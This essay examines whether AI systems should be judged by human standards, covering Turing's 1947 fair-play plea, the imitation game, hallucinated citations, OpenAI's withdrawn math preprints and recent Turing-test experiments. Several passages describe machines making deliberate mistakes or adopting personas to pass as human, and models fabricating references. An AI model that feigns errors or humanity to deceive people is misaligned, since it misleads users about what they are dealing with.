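# Whether AI should be judged by the same standard as people when it does a human task

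## The same mistake made by a person and by a machine

Whether AI should meet the same standard as people when it does a human task is an old question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It is now a practical one too, because machines mark homework, drive cars and summarise documents. Many people judge a machine's mistake at this work differently from a person's, even when the two look the same. That difference may be unfair to the machine or to the person, or there may be a good reason for it. The mathematician Alan Turing asked for "fair play" for machines in 1947. Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed testing machines by whether a questioner could tell their typed answers from a person's.

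### One invented source

Suppose a ministry wants a two-page summary of a long report on flood defences. A research assistant and an AI system each write one, working from the same report and the same request. Both summaries are accurate except that each cites a nonexistent journal article to support a claim about the cost of sea walls. Both references look right because the journal is real, the supposed author works on coastal engineering, and the year is plausible. An official looks up the two articles and finds neither.

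The official will want to know whether the assistant made the article up. If she did, she is dishonest, and if she muddled two references or copied one without checking it, she is careless. Either way, the official assumes that she knew what a reference is for, could have checked it and was expected to do so as part of her job. Hardly anyone would conclude that she does not understand what a source is.

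When an AI system makes the mistake, it is usually called a "hallucination", the term for plausible but false output from such systems. The term does not imply lying or laziness, because it presupposes that the system had no intention to deceive. But someone who therefore judges the system more favorably than the human assistant on honesty may well judge it less able, concluding that it does not understand what it writes or that none of its references can be trusted.

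*谁的锅？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn the index numbers of papers into formatted references, and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in any public database. The article calls this a typical AI hallucination, but the journal's rules make authors fully responsible for whatever a generative tool contributes. The article also reports an earlier Hong Kong case in which the senior author gave up his post as associate dean and a doctoral student faced the university's disciplinary procedure.

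*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that putting unverified references to non-existent works into a paper amounts to fabrication, which it treats as indistinguishable from falsification, a kind of misconduct recognised by the main professional bodies in engineering and computing. On that view, an author can commit misconduct by failing to check that the references exist, even without inventing anything. Nobody opens a misconduct inquiry into Copilot, but people can face scrutiny however senior they are. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an editorial on academic freedom by two editors of one of its own journals.

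Still, the retracted commentary offers a less direct comparison than the flood-defence example, where the person and the machine each write a whole summary. In the commentary, the tool produced the references and the authors failed to check them.

### Task, standard, failure and verdict

A *task* is a piece of work with an aim, such as summarising a report so that an official can rely on the summary. A *standard* is the rule an assessor uses to judge a performance as good, acceptable or failed. A standard for summaries might require that every source exists and supports the claim that cites it, while a laxer one might allow a single bad reference in a first draft. A *failure* is a performance that falls below the standard, so whether a summary is a failure depends on which standard the assessor applies.

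An *evaluation concept* is one we use to judge the performer as well as the result, such as "understands", "careless" or "dishonest". The sentence "This article does not exist" contains no evaluation concept because it describes only the reference, not whoever supplied it. *Diverging verdicts* are different judgments of a person and an AI system for the same failure at what appears to be the same task. The definition includes "appears" because people who disagree about the verdicts often disagree about whether the task was the same.

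People can explain a person's mistake and a machine's mistake differently without judging them differently. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) studied how computer science students respond to a tutor they believe to be human or AI. One participant attributed an AI's marking mistake to the limits of AI memory, and another attributed a marking mistake to ordinary human fallibility. These remarks come from only two participants. Across the study, students found the feedback about equally helpful and reliable whether they believed the tutor was human or AI.

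When people do judge a human and a machine differently for the same mistake, they may blame the machine either less or more than the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

### How a language model comes to cite a work that does not exist

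The AI system in the example is a language model, or a product that contains one. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Because of this randomness, the same request can produce different answers.

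The probabilities depend on internal numbers, often billions of them, which developers set in training. They run the program over a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. Further training favours answers that people rate as helpful or that pass an automatic check. The numbers stay fixed in ordinary use, so an answer depends on them, the text of the request, and any text that a search engine or other tool adds.

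A reference follows a regular pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, and text can fit that pattern perfectly even when no such article exists. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, notes that general-purpose chatbots assemble plausible references from patterns in their training data rather than looking them up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two early tests, both from 2023. In one, ChatGPT supplied five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the index numbers beside them led to unrelated papers. In the other, which covered 42 topics, 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4, were completely fabricated. The invented articles always carried the names of real journals.

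A machine can invent a source without malfunctioning. Turing separated "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine types something false. Even a sound method for drawing conclusions from experience will sometimes lead to a wrong one. An invented source is usually an error of conclusion. The assistant's may be one too if she misremembered, but it is hardly an error if she made the article up on purpose.

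In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some references had no match even before language models came into wide use, mainly because of formatting faults or works missing from the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier rate. They estimated that the four collections they searched would contain 146,932 invented references for 2025, based on extending the trend up to August to the end of the year. A separate study in *The Lancet*, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises, found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

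Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* study, began it after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary inserted a false reference. He missed it, although he works on AI and had checked the list. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, he says that people used to get a page number wrong or misreport an article's findings, but the article existed, whereas the false references that AI generates point to articles that do not exist. Topaz does not attribute the whole rise to AI, and also mentions commercial paper-writing services and weak checking by journals. If he is right about the older errors, the research assistant's mistake is unusual for a person, while AI systems have a long record of making it.

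That record is changing, though. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the prompts from the 42-topic test to recent models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that free and low-cost models are probably not getting better in legal work. "AI systems invent sources" is therefore now a fair description of only some systems, and a verdict on the summary may depend on which systems the person judging it has in mind.

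### The imitation game

Hiding which performer is the machine can keep a judge from treating it differently. Turing built his test, the imitation game, on this idea, and first described it as a game for people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator of either sex, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter between the two rooms, so that their voices don't give them away.

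Then a machine takes the part of A. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He offers this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He does not restate all the rules, but he later has a man take the part of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the form now usual, in which an interrogator must tell which of two players is a person and which is a machine. The interrogator knows beforehand that one of them is a machine, so a program that fools people who suspect nothing has not passed.

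Typed messages also exclude traits Turing thought irrelevant. He didn't want to penalise a machine for its looks, any more than a man for being slower than an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, claiming to have no talent for poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't remark on the error there. He later explains that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away and that one programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, so in this game the kind of mistake people make can count in the machine's favour.

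Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Blind guessing would give 50 per cent. He expected these computers to store about a billion binary digits, or some 125 megabytes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. The programs of 2000 fell far short of the 70 per cent mark, though language models have since reached it in five-minute tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the prediction is separate from the test, and that an experimenter can choose another percentage or a longer conversation without giving up Turing's idea.

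### Five explanations of diverging verdicts

The official who calls the assistant careless and the AI system a hallucinating machine may have any of five explanations behind the difference.

1. Prejudice. The official judges the machine by what it is, and would give another verdict on the same page without knowing who or what had written it.
2. The tasks or their conditions differ. The assistant may have had a library database and a free afternoon, and the AI system no search tool and a limit on the length of its answer.
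3. The same failure is evidence of different things. Different causes may lie behind an invented source in the two cases, so that it supports one conclusion about the rest of the assistant's work and another about the rest of the system's.
4. The consequences differ. The assistant writes for one office, whereas the same AI system may write for thousands, and a reprimand that would change her habits has no obvious counterpart for the system.
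5. The evaluation concept has a gap. People worked out the rules for using words such as "careless" and "dishonest" on one another, and for a machine those rules may give no answer or conflicting answers.

More than one of these can apply at once, and they can have opposite effects. The lack of a search tool may be a reason to judge the AI system leniently, and its thousands of users a reason to judge it strictly. An official who knows both facts may still be prejudiced.

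## Turing's demand for fair play

Turing suspected that people would forgive a mathematician's mistakes but hold the same mistakes against a machine. He said so on 20 February 1947, at the end of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. Most of the lecture describes the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, an electronic computer he had designed but nobody had built yet. At that time, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 of them.

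He also described how a machine might alter its own instructions as it worked, until nobody could recognise them, and still produce the results its designers wanted, more efficiently than before. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought one would then have to regard the machine as showing intelligence. In the closing passage of the lecture, he answered people who found the idea of an intelligent machine contradictory.

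### The objection from undecidability

Some of these people meant that machines are rigid. Turing replied that the machines built so far had very little storage and no discretion. He gave more time to an argument from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, called undecidable, no machine can correctly determine whether each formula has a proof.

The trouble comes from formulas that have no proof. A machine can check all possible proofs in order of length to see whether any of them proves a given formula. If a proof exists, the machine eventually finds it. If none exists, the search may never end, and the machine may find nothing along the way that shows there is no proof.

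No method can avoid this limit in every case, and a modern version of the proof is short. Suppose a machine H could always answer correctly whether a given program will stop or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. In an undecidable system such as ordinary first-order logic, a logician can write, for each program, a formula that is provable exactly when the program stops. A machine that correctly sorted all formulas into provable and unprovable could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

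The objection to intelligent machines then runs as follows.

1. In an undecidable system, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable.
2. So a machine that never gives a wrong answer must give no answer at all for some formulas.
3. A mathematician who meets such a formula looks for new methods of proof, and ought eventually to reach a decision about it.
4. So mathematicians can do something that no machine can, and no machine is intelligent.

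Premise 3 is the weak one. In his 1950 paper, Turing pointed out that people had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. Also, anyone who finds a question that a machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since a different one may get it right. In 1947, Turing had not challenged the premise, but had asked what happens while the mathematician is looking for his new methods.

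### Blunders that do not count

What happens, of course, is that the mathematician gets things wrong. Set out in steps, the reply is this.

1. No machine can answer every question of this kind and always be right.
2. An engineer can build a machine that always answers, provided that it may sometimes be wrong.
3. A mathematician trying out new techniques is sometimes wrong too.
4. People treat his blunders as not counting and give him another chance.
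5. A machine at the same task should get the same allowance.
6. So an occasional wrong answer is no better evidence against the machine's intelligence than against the mathematician's.

Under premise 5, the demand for *fair play*, people should judge a machine by the same standard as a person doing the same task, and make the same allowances. Turing does not argue for this premise. He seems to think his audience will accept it once they notice the contrast in how they treat the two, and he predicts that without this reminder they would show the machine "no mercy".

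Premise 2 is easy to satisfy. An engineer could stop the search for a proof after a million steps and have the machine answer "unprovable" if it has found none. The machine would then always answer, and its only mistakes would be calling some provable statements "unprovable".

Turing concludes that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorem alone rules out only a machine that is always right and always answers, so an infallible machine must sometimes give no answer. Concluding that such a machine is not intelligent also requires the objector's assumption that an intelligent reasoner can decide any formula sooner or later. Under that assumption, an intelligent machine must be fallible. It does not follow that every fallible machine is intelligent, and the machine that gives up after a million steps plainly isn't. Turing claims only that the theorems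 show "almost exactly" what he concludes. He adds that they leave open how much intelligence a machine may display if it makes no pretence at infallibility.

The theorem also applies only to certain tasks, such as deciding whether any given formula has a proof. A machine can still be infallible at adding whole numbers, or at checking whether a given text is a valid proof, because each of these takes a finite number of steps under fixed rules.

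In the same lecture, Turing also asked more of the machine than of the human clerk. Before his plea for leniency, he remarked that a human computer can usually use common sense to judge how accurate an answer is. Nobody can rely on that with a digital computer, he said, so the limits of error must rest on proved inequalities. He also wanted programmers to make the ACE test its own results as it ran and stop when a test failed. These demands are consistent with his plea if the leniency is for attempts at something new and the strictness is for routine calculation, though he does not make that distinction himself.

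### Training and contact with people

Turing goes on to argue that it is also unfair to expect a machine to build up many of its instructions unaided. A mathematician has always had a long training, which he likens to putting instruction tables (programs, in today's language) into a machine. Even trained people, he says, add little to what is already known, so "why should we expect more of a machine?"

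Turing then restates the point by saying that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards. He suggests chess, because each of the opponent's moves provides this contact. This plea is about what happens before the test. Testing a machine without such preparation would be unfair even if the examiner overlooked all its mistakes.

Present language models more than meet this condition, because they are trained on more text than anyone could read. Turing asked people not to expect a machine to manage without teaching. That argument does not excuse models that have had so much of it, and may now count against them. If an assistant with three years in the office deserves less indulgence than a new one, a system trained on a great many correctly formatted references might deserve less indulgence than either when it invents a reference.

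### Fair-play conditions in the 1950 paper

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* does not use the phrase "fair play", but it includes most of the conditions for it. One condition is that the players communicate by typed messages. A player may boast of strength or beauty, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, which have nothing to do with thinking, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

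Turing develops his plea about training into a plan to program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educate it. He expects this to take about as much work as educating a human child. The schooling could not be identical, he says, because the machine might have no legs or eyes, and the other children would make excessive fun of it. He also expects the first child machine to be poor, so the experimenter would have to try another and see whether it learns better.

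Fallibility comes back as well, now as a result of learning. Turing observes that learnt processes do not give a hundred per cent certainty of result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". A machine that can change its ways in the light of experience may also, for the same reason, go wrong. This is a better ground for tolerance than the 1947 appeal to even-handedness, since it connects the mistakes with the ability that people are testing for. (The wrong sum in the sample exchange has another purpose, which is to disguise the machine.)

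The imitation game drops an earlier allowance, since its rules include no second chance. A single answer that no person would give may end the round, however good the other answers were.

Turing raises the complaint that the odds in his imitation game are "weighted too heavily against the machine". A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man even if it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it does could be very different from what a man does. Turing calls this objection very strong, but he answers that it need not trouble anyone if someone builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

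That answer protects only the machines that pass. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. In the same way, anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but some living patients cannot breathe unaided. A machine may fail because it cannot think, or because it thinks in a way that no one would mistake for a person's. By Turing's own principle, a judge who takes failure in the game as proof that a machine cannot think has not given it fair play.

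### A benchmark or a demand for equal standards

In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, the philosopher Daniel Estrada (2017) reads Turing's game as a test of whether a machine meets the standards that people use to judge one another at the same task. Conversation matters only because people already treat someone who can hold one as intelligent. If they had used chess for this purpose, fair play would have required a game of chess. Most commentators instead take the game as a benchmark, so that a machine nobody can tell from a person counts as intelligent. Estrada thinks this misses the point of Turing's 1947 plea.

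The two readings lead to different complaints about a test. Someone who takes the game as a benchmark may object, as many philosophers have, that imitation is a poor measure of intelligence. That objection does not count against the demand for equal standards, since a person can make the demand without believing that the machine thinks. Estrada objects to hostile interrogation, because an intelligent person might do badly under it too. He also thinks that suspecting a machine of mere imitation changes the standard, because people in conversation do not usually suspect one another of it.

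In his 1950 paper, Turing notes that examiners already use a version of his game, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He was proposing to give machines an examination that people already take. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* quotes his view that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical" and depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing observed. If so, it makes sense to control what the observer knows.

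The same example also counts against part of Estrada's case, though. Examiners hold a viva because they do suspect some people of mere imitation, and they question them hard to find out. Suspicion is unfair to a machine only if a person in the same position would escape it. The game's scoring also fits the benchmark reading better. The interrogator guesses which player is the machine instead of marking the conversation as good or bad, and nobody judges a person's conversation by such a guess. The demand for equal standards explains why Turing hid the players, but not why the machine has to be taken for a human being.

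Estrada also misdescribes the plea at one point. Turing asks people to excuse mistakes, but Estrada takes him to be saying that it would be strange to require a machine to make mistakes as a sign of intelligence, since nobody requires this of a mathematician. Turing never complains in the lecture that people demand mistakes.

Estrada's most useful claim is that a breach of fair play shows people use several standards for one task and have no single framework for everyone who does it. People might, for instance, expect driverless cars to meet stricter safety standards than human drivers. Estrada calls this a breach, but adds that it isn't necessarily unethical or in need of correction. In this neutral sense, a *double standard* is the use of different standards for the same task, whether or not anyone can justify the difference.

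The official with the two flood-defence summaries may be using a double standard without knowing it. If the official sends the assistant's summary back for correction but throws the machine's away, the same fault, an invented reference, is being treated in two ways. Fair play would be satisfied if the official sent both back or threw both away, though defenders of machines don't usually have the second in mind. Because equal treatment allows either, the official can choose between them only by knowing what a summary is for and how much harm a false reference does.

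### Does universal computation make the two alike?

Estrada grants that a difference between people and machines might justify different standards. Like Turing, as he reads him, he thinks that no essential difference exists, and he gives this argument:

1. The brain is a machine that thinks.
2. A digital computer can do the work of any other machine.
3. So a digital computer can think.

He calls the argument valid and sound. Premise 2 is his version of universality, a property that Turing discovered in the 1930s, but it is a stronger claim than Turing made in 1950. Turing said then that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any *discrete-state machine*, one that moves in definite steps between definite states, like a light switch. The computer needs a new program for each machine it mimics. Turing also said that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine,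 because a small error in the information about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the next.

Turing deals with the problem by lowering the demand. He imagines asking a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would type. But it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. That is enough for the imitation game, but premise 2 also requires the assumption that whatever matters in the brain's work survives this kind of approximation. The assumption may well be true, but it is not part of the mathematics.

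Even a repaired argument is about what some possible program could do, whereas the ministry's AI system is one particular program. Turing said explicitly that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not those in use. The ministry's payroll computer is also a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, but no one thinks this entitles it to be treated as a colleague.

Two performers compute the same mathematical function if they give the same output for every input, but that does not settle whether an assessor is evaluating them for the same thing. Suppose two children both answer 56 to "seven times eight", one by adding up eights and the other from a table learnt by heart. A teacher who is marking the sums marks both correct, but one who wants to know whether they understand multiplication asks how they did it, and may give them different reports even if both would get every sum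 in the book right.

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, imagined an extreme case of this, a machine with a stored reply to every possible input. It would do as well in Turing's game as a person, only by looking things up. Copeland answers that such a table would be astronomically large and that nobody could search it in a reasonable time. The example shows that an unthinking machine could pass the test in some possible world, but Turing needed only that none would pass in the actual world. This is a persuasive defence of the test, but it doesn't apply to the children, because their tables are small and actually exist.

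A supporter of fair play can still reply that the difference between the children is a difference between two people. If it matters how a machine arrived at an answer, it also matters how a person did, and an assessor who asks this only about machines applies a double standard. The reasons for asking should be the same even where the findings differ. That seems right, and it does not depend on universal computation. Universality is most useful when the assessor cares only about outputs. It settles very little about words such as "understands", which describe the performer.

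### Why people get a second chance

Turing never says why the mathematician deserves his second chance, but his phrase "trying out new techniques" suggests one reason. Anyone who attempts something new will sometimes fail, so a failure is weak evidence of inability. The same reasoning applies to a machine, provided that it too is attempting something new and has some record of success.

People also expect one another to learn from mistakes. This standard is harder to apply to a language model, because the numbers inside it stay fixed in ordinary use. A model that invents a source on Monday is no less likely to invent one on Tuesday, unless someone gives it a warning or a search tool. Its developers may later train a better version, but giving that version a second chance means trying a different set of numbers under the same brand name. Turing's child machine was closer to a pupil, since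 he wanted a punishment signal to make whatever it had just done less likely to recur.

A person can also answer for an error and explain it, though mercy often comes only after an inquiry. Retraction Watch, on a page headed *'Give this paper a good review'*, describes what happened after the editors of the higher-education journal published an editorial with false references. Taylor & Francis asked the authors for more details, found that their responses did not address its concerns, and retracted the editorial on 12 November. The same page covers Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden. After an anonymous complaint about references in her latest book, she denied that any were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes". The national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

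An AI system can give an explanation of its mistake when asked, and the explanation may correctly identify the faulty step. But it may not describe what happened inside the system, and the system bears no penalty if the explanation is false. The company that built the system can answer for it, much as an employer answers for a trainee.

These reasons support different kinds of mercy. Learning from errors and answering for them are reasons to trust someone with the next piece of work. But a mathematician who dies the day after publishing a mistaken proof will never do either, and nobody thinks less of his intelligence for that. Turing was talking about testing a machine's "I.Q.", and for that purpose it is enough that able people often blunder when they try hard things. The official could therefore refuse the AI system a second commission and still owe it fair play when judging its ability.

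### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

Turing's example of a machine making blunders in new mathematics is no longer hypothetical. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its internal models, with progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

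People often make sign errors in mathematics, writing a plus where there should be a minus. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error led to the withdrawal of three papers and that he expected people to find more errors. OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn paper to explain the gap. It also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

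OpenAI more or less asked for fair play. A spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors promptly and withdraws a paper when it cannot repair it, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Mathematicians who find an error in their own preprint also correct or withdraw it, and their colleagues rarely conclude that they cannot do mathematics.

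Three papers out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, and adding the 14 revised ones brings the figure to 2.4 per cent. Both figures count only the problems that people had found and OpenAI had acted on within about a day, so neither is an error rate. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, the whole set would take one person about fourteen years. No mathematician has ever posted 722 papers in a day, so there is no established human practice to copy. The nearest equivalent would be a very productive colleague who was unpopular for leaving most of the checking to others.

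Some of the hostility was of this kind. An association of professional mathematicians, whose name translates roughly as the Human Mathematics Association, issued a statement on 7 October. According to 金融界, it said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that releasing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, reposted the statement. None of these objections depends on the sign. The association's declared aim is to protect mathematics from AI, so it would presumably have objected even if all 722 papers had been perfect.

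OpenAI had faced a more direct demand for equal standards in August, when it released ten earlier results. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the company's model as brilliant at mathematics but far behind people in academic rigour. The critics judged the AI-generated papers by the rules of conduct for human authors, and the papers fared worse by that standard. Anyone who wants a machine to be given the same allowances as a mathematician can expect others to demand that it meet the same obligations.

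### Proofs that a computer has checked

In a growing part of mathematics, proofs can be checked without anyone deciding how lenient to be with the author. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every statement has an exact meaning. A small program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects a proof with a sign error in an essential step, whoever made the error.

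Without such a check, the reader depends on experts. In February, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. Experts are few and have to choose which manuscripts to read. The author's reputation, or the fact that the author is a machine, can easily affect that choice.

The checking program receives no information about the author, so it treats a person and a machine the same. It is also stricter than most human referees. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, whether the author is a person or a machine.

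Formal checking also changes how Turing's remark about infallibility should be read. A model may guess and fail many times while it searches for a proof. If it releases only the proofs that pass the check, its published answers are never wrong, but it sometimes gives no answer, like the silent machine in the 1947 objection. Turing proposed accepting occasional mistakes instead of silence, whereas mathematicians who use Lean accept silence to avoid mistakes and seem content with that. One system can combine a fallible search with an infallible check because searching and checking are different tasks.

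A checked proof shows very little about its author. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The proofs don't record the problems on which the model made no progress. A reader who wants to use a theorem can ignore those failures, but anyone judging the model's mathematical ability would have to count them, as they would for a person.

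Few tasks have a checker of this kind. For the flood-defence summaries, a program can look up whether a cited article exists, but a person, or another fallible machine, has to read the article to judge whether it supports the claim about the cost of sea walls.

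## Imitating a person and doing a task well

In Turing's sample exchange, the answer given for 34957 plus 70764 is 105621, which is 100 less than the correct sum, 105721. This is the kind of mistake a person makes by forgetting to carry a 1 when adding on paper. The tens column adds up to 12 (5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units), so a 1 should be carried to the hundreds. Without it, the hundreds column adds up to 16 instead of 17, so the answer has a 6 there instead of a 7.

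A payroll office would reject a wrong sum, but in the imitation game the error can help a machine pass as a person. A performance meets the *success standard* if it achieves the aim of the task, whether or not it looks human. It meets the *imitation standard* if a judge cannot tell it from a person's. The two standards often agree, since a correct sum typed after half a minute would meet both. They conflict when an improvement makes the performance less like a person's, as when a machine does arithmetic instantly and without error.

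### Mistakes on purpose

A single wrong answer can outweigh many correct ones if the interrogator believes that computers don't make such mistakes. Suppose people get a sum of this size wrong one time in ten, and a computer that isn't imitating a person gets it wrong one time in a million. An interrogator who starts with even odds and sees a wrong answer should then think a person 100,000 times more likely than a computer. A right answer moves the odds only to 10 to 9 in favour of the computer, because people usually get the sum right too. Even twenty right answers in a row would make the computer only about eight times more likely. If the interrogator knows that a program may add wrongly on purpose, the mistake is no longer evidence of a person.

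In 1991, the first Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, went to a program that succeeded partly because it imitated human typing errors. *The Economist* wrote about it under the headline "Artificial Stupidity".

Others gave their programs a character that would excuse mistakes. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby made his chatbot PARRY imitate a paranoid patient, whom people would not expect to give straight answers. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who wrote English as a foreign language. In June 2014, at a University of Reading event at the Royal Society in London, 10 of 30 judges took it for a person after five minutes of typing.

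The organisers announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test, after turning the 70 per cent in Turing's prediction into a pass mark. The program posed as a boy with shaky English. His age and English made the judges expect less, but they did not make the program better at answering questions, and nobody would have used it to find information.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

Language models no longer need to pretend to be a foreign child to pass as human, but adopting a persona still helps. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen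 for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The machine replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The minimal instruction told the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. In other rounds GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also received a *persona*, an instruction to write like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the machine as the person,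 which would be 50 per cent if interrogators were guessing.

| Machine | Instruction | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | not tested |

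The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, though it presumably did not improve the model's arithmetic or medical knowledge. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undo the result, because every program needs instructions, and a model without any would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it also means that a paragraph about slang can change how well a model does by the imitation standard. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing knowledge.

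ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o at imitating a person, although GPT-4o does far better at almost any task by the success standard. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The model was therefore not strictly indistinguishable from people, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right that often. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that GPT-4.5 matched this idea better than the real people did. They add that people might have done as well if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

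### When people fail to pass as people

Many people read about a chatbot's conversation without being able to question it themselves. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied judges in this position in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, using 500 transcripts from an earlier test in which each interrogator had talked to one witness. In their *displaced* test, 109 students each read 50 transcripts and said whether the witness was a person or an AI. They judged the best GPT-4 witness human 78 per cent of the time, and the real people only 58 per cent.

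In the *inverted* test, language models were the judges. GPT-4 called the same GPT-4 witness human in 71 per cent of cases and real people human in 35 per cent. It classified ELIZA as a machine every time, so it was not labelling every witness human. The original interrogators judged 65 per cent of these conversations correctly, compared with 49 per cent for the student readers and 36 per cent for GPT-4. The students came from a different population than the interrogators, so being unable to ask questions may not fully explain the students' lower accuracy.

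These results suggest that the imitation standard depends heavily on the judge. Most of the people in the sample failed it when GPT-4 was the judge, but a person can fail it without doing anything badly, so the result does not show that they were poor at conversation.

### What interrogators took as signs of a machine

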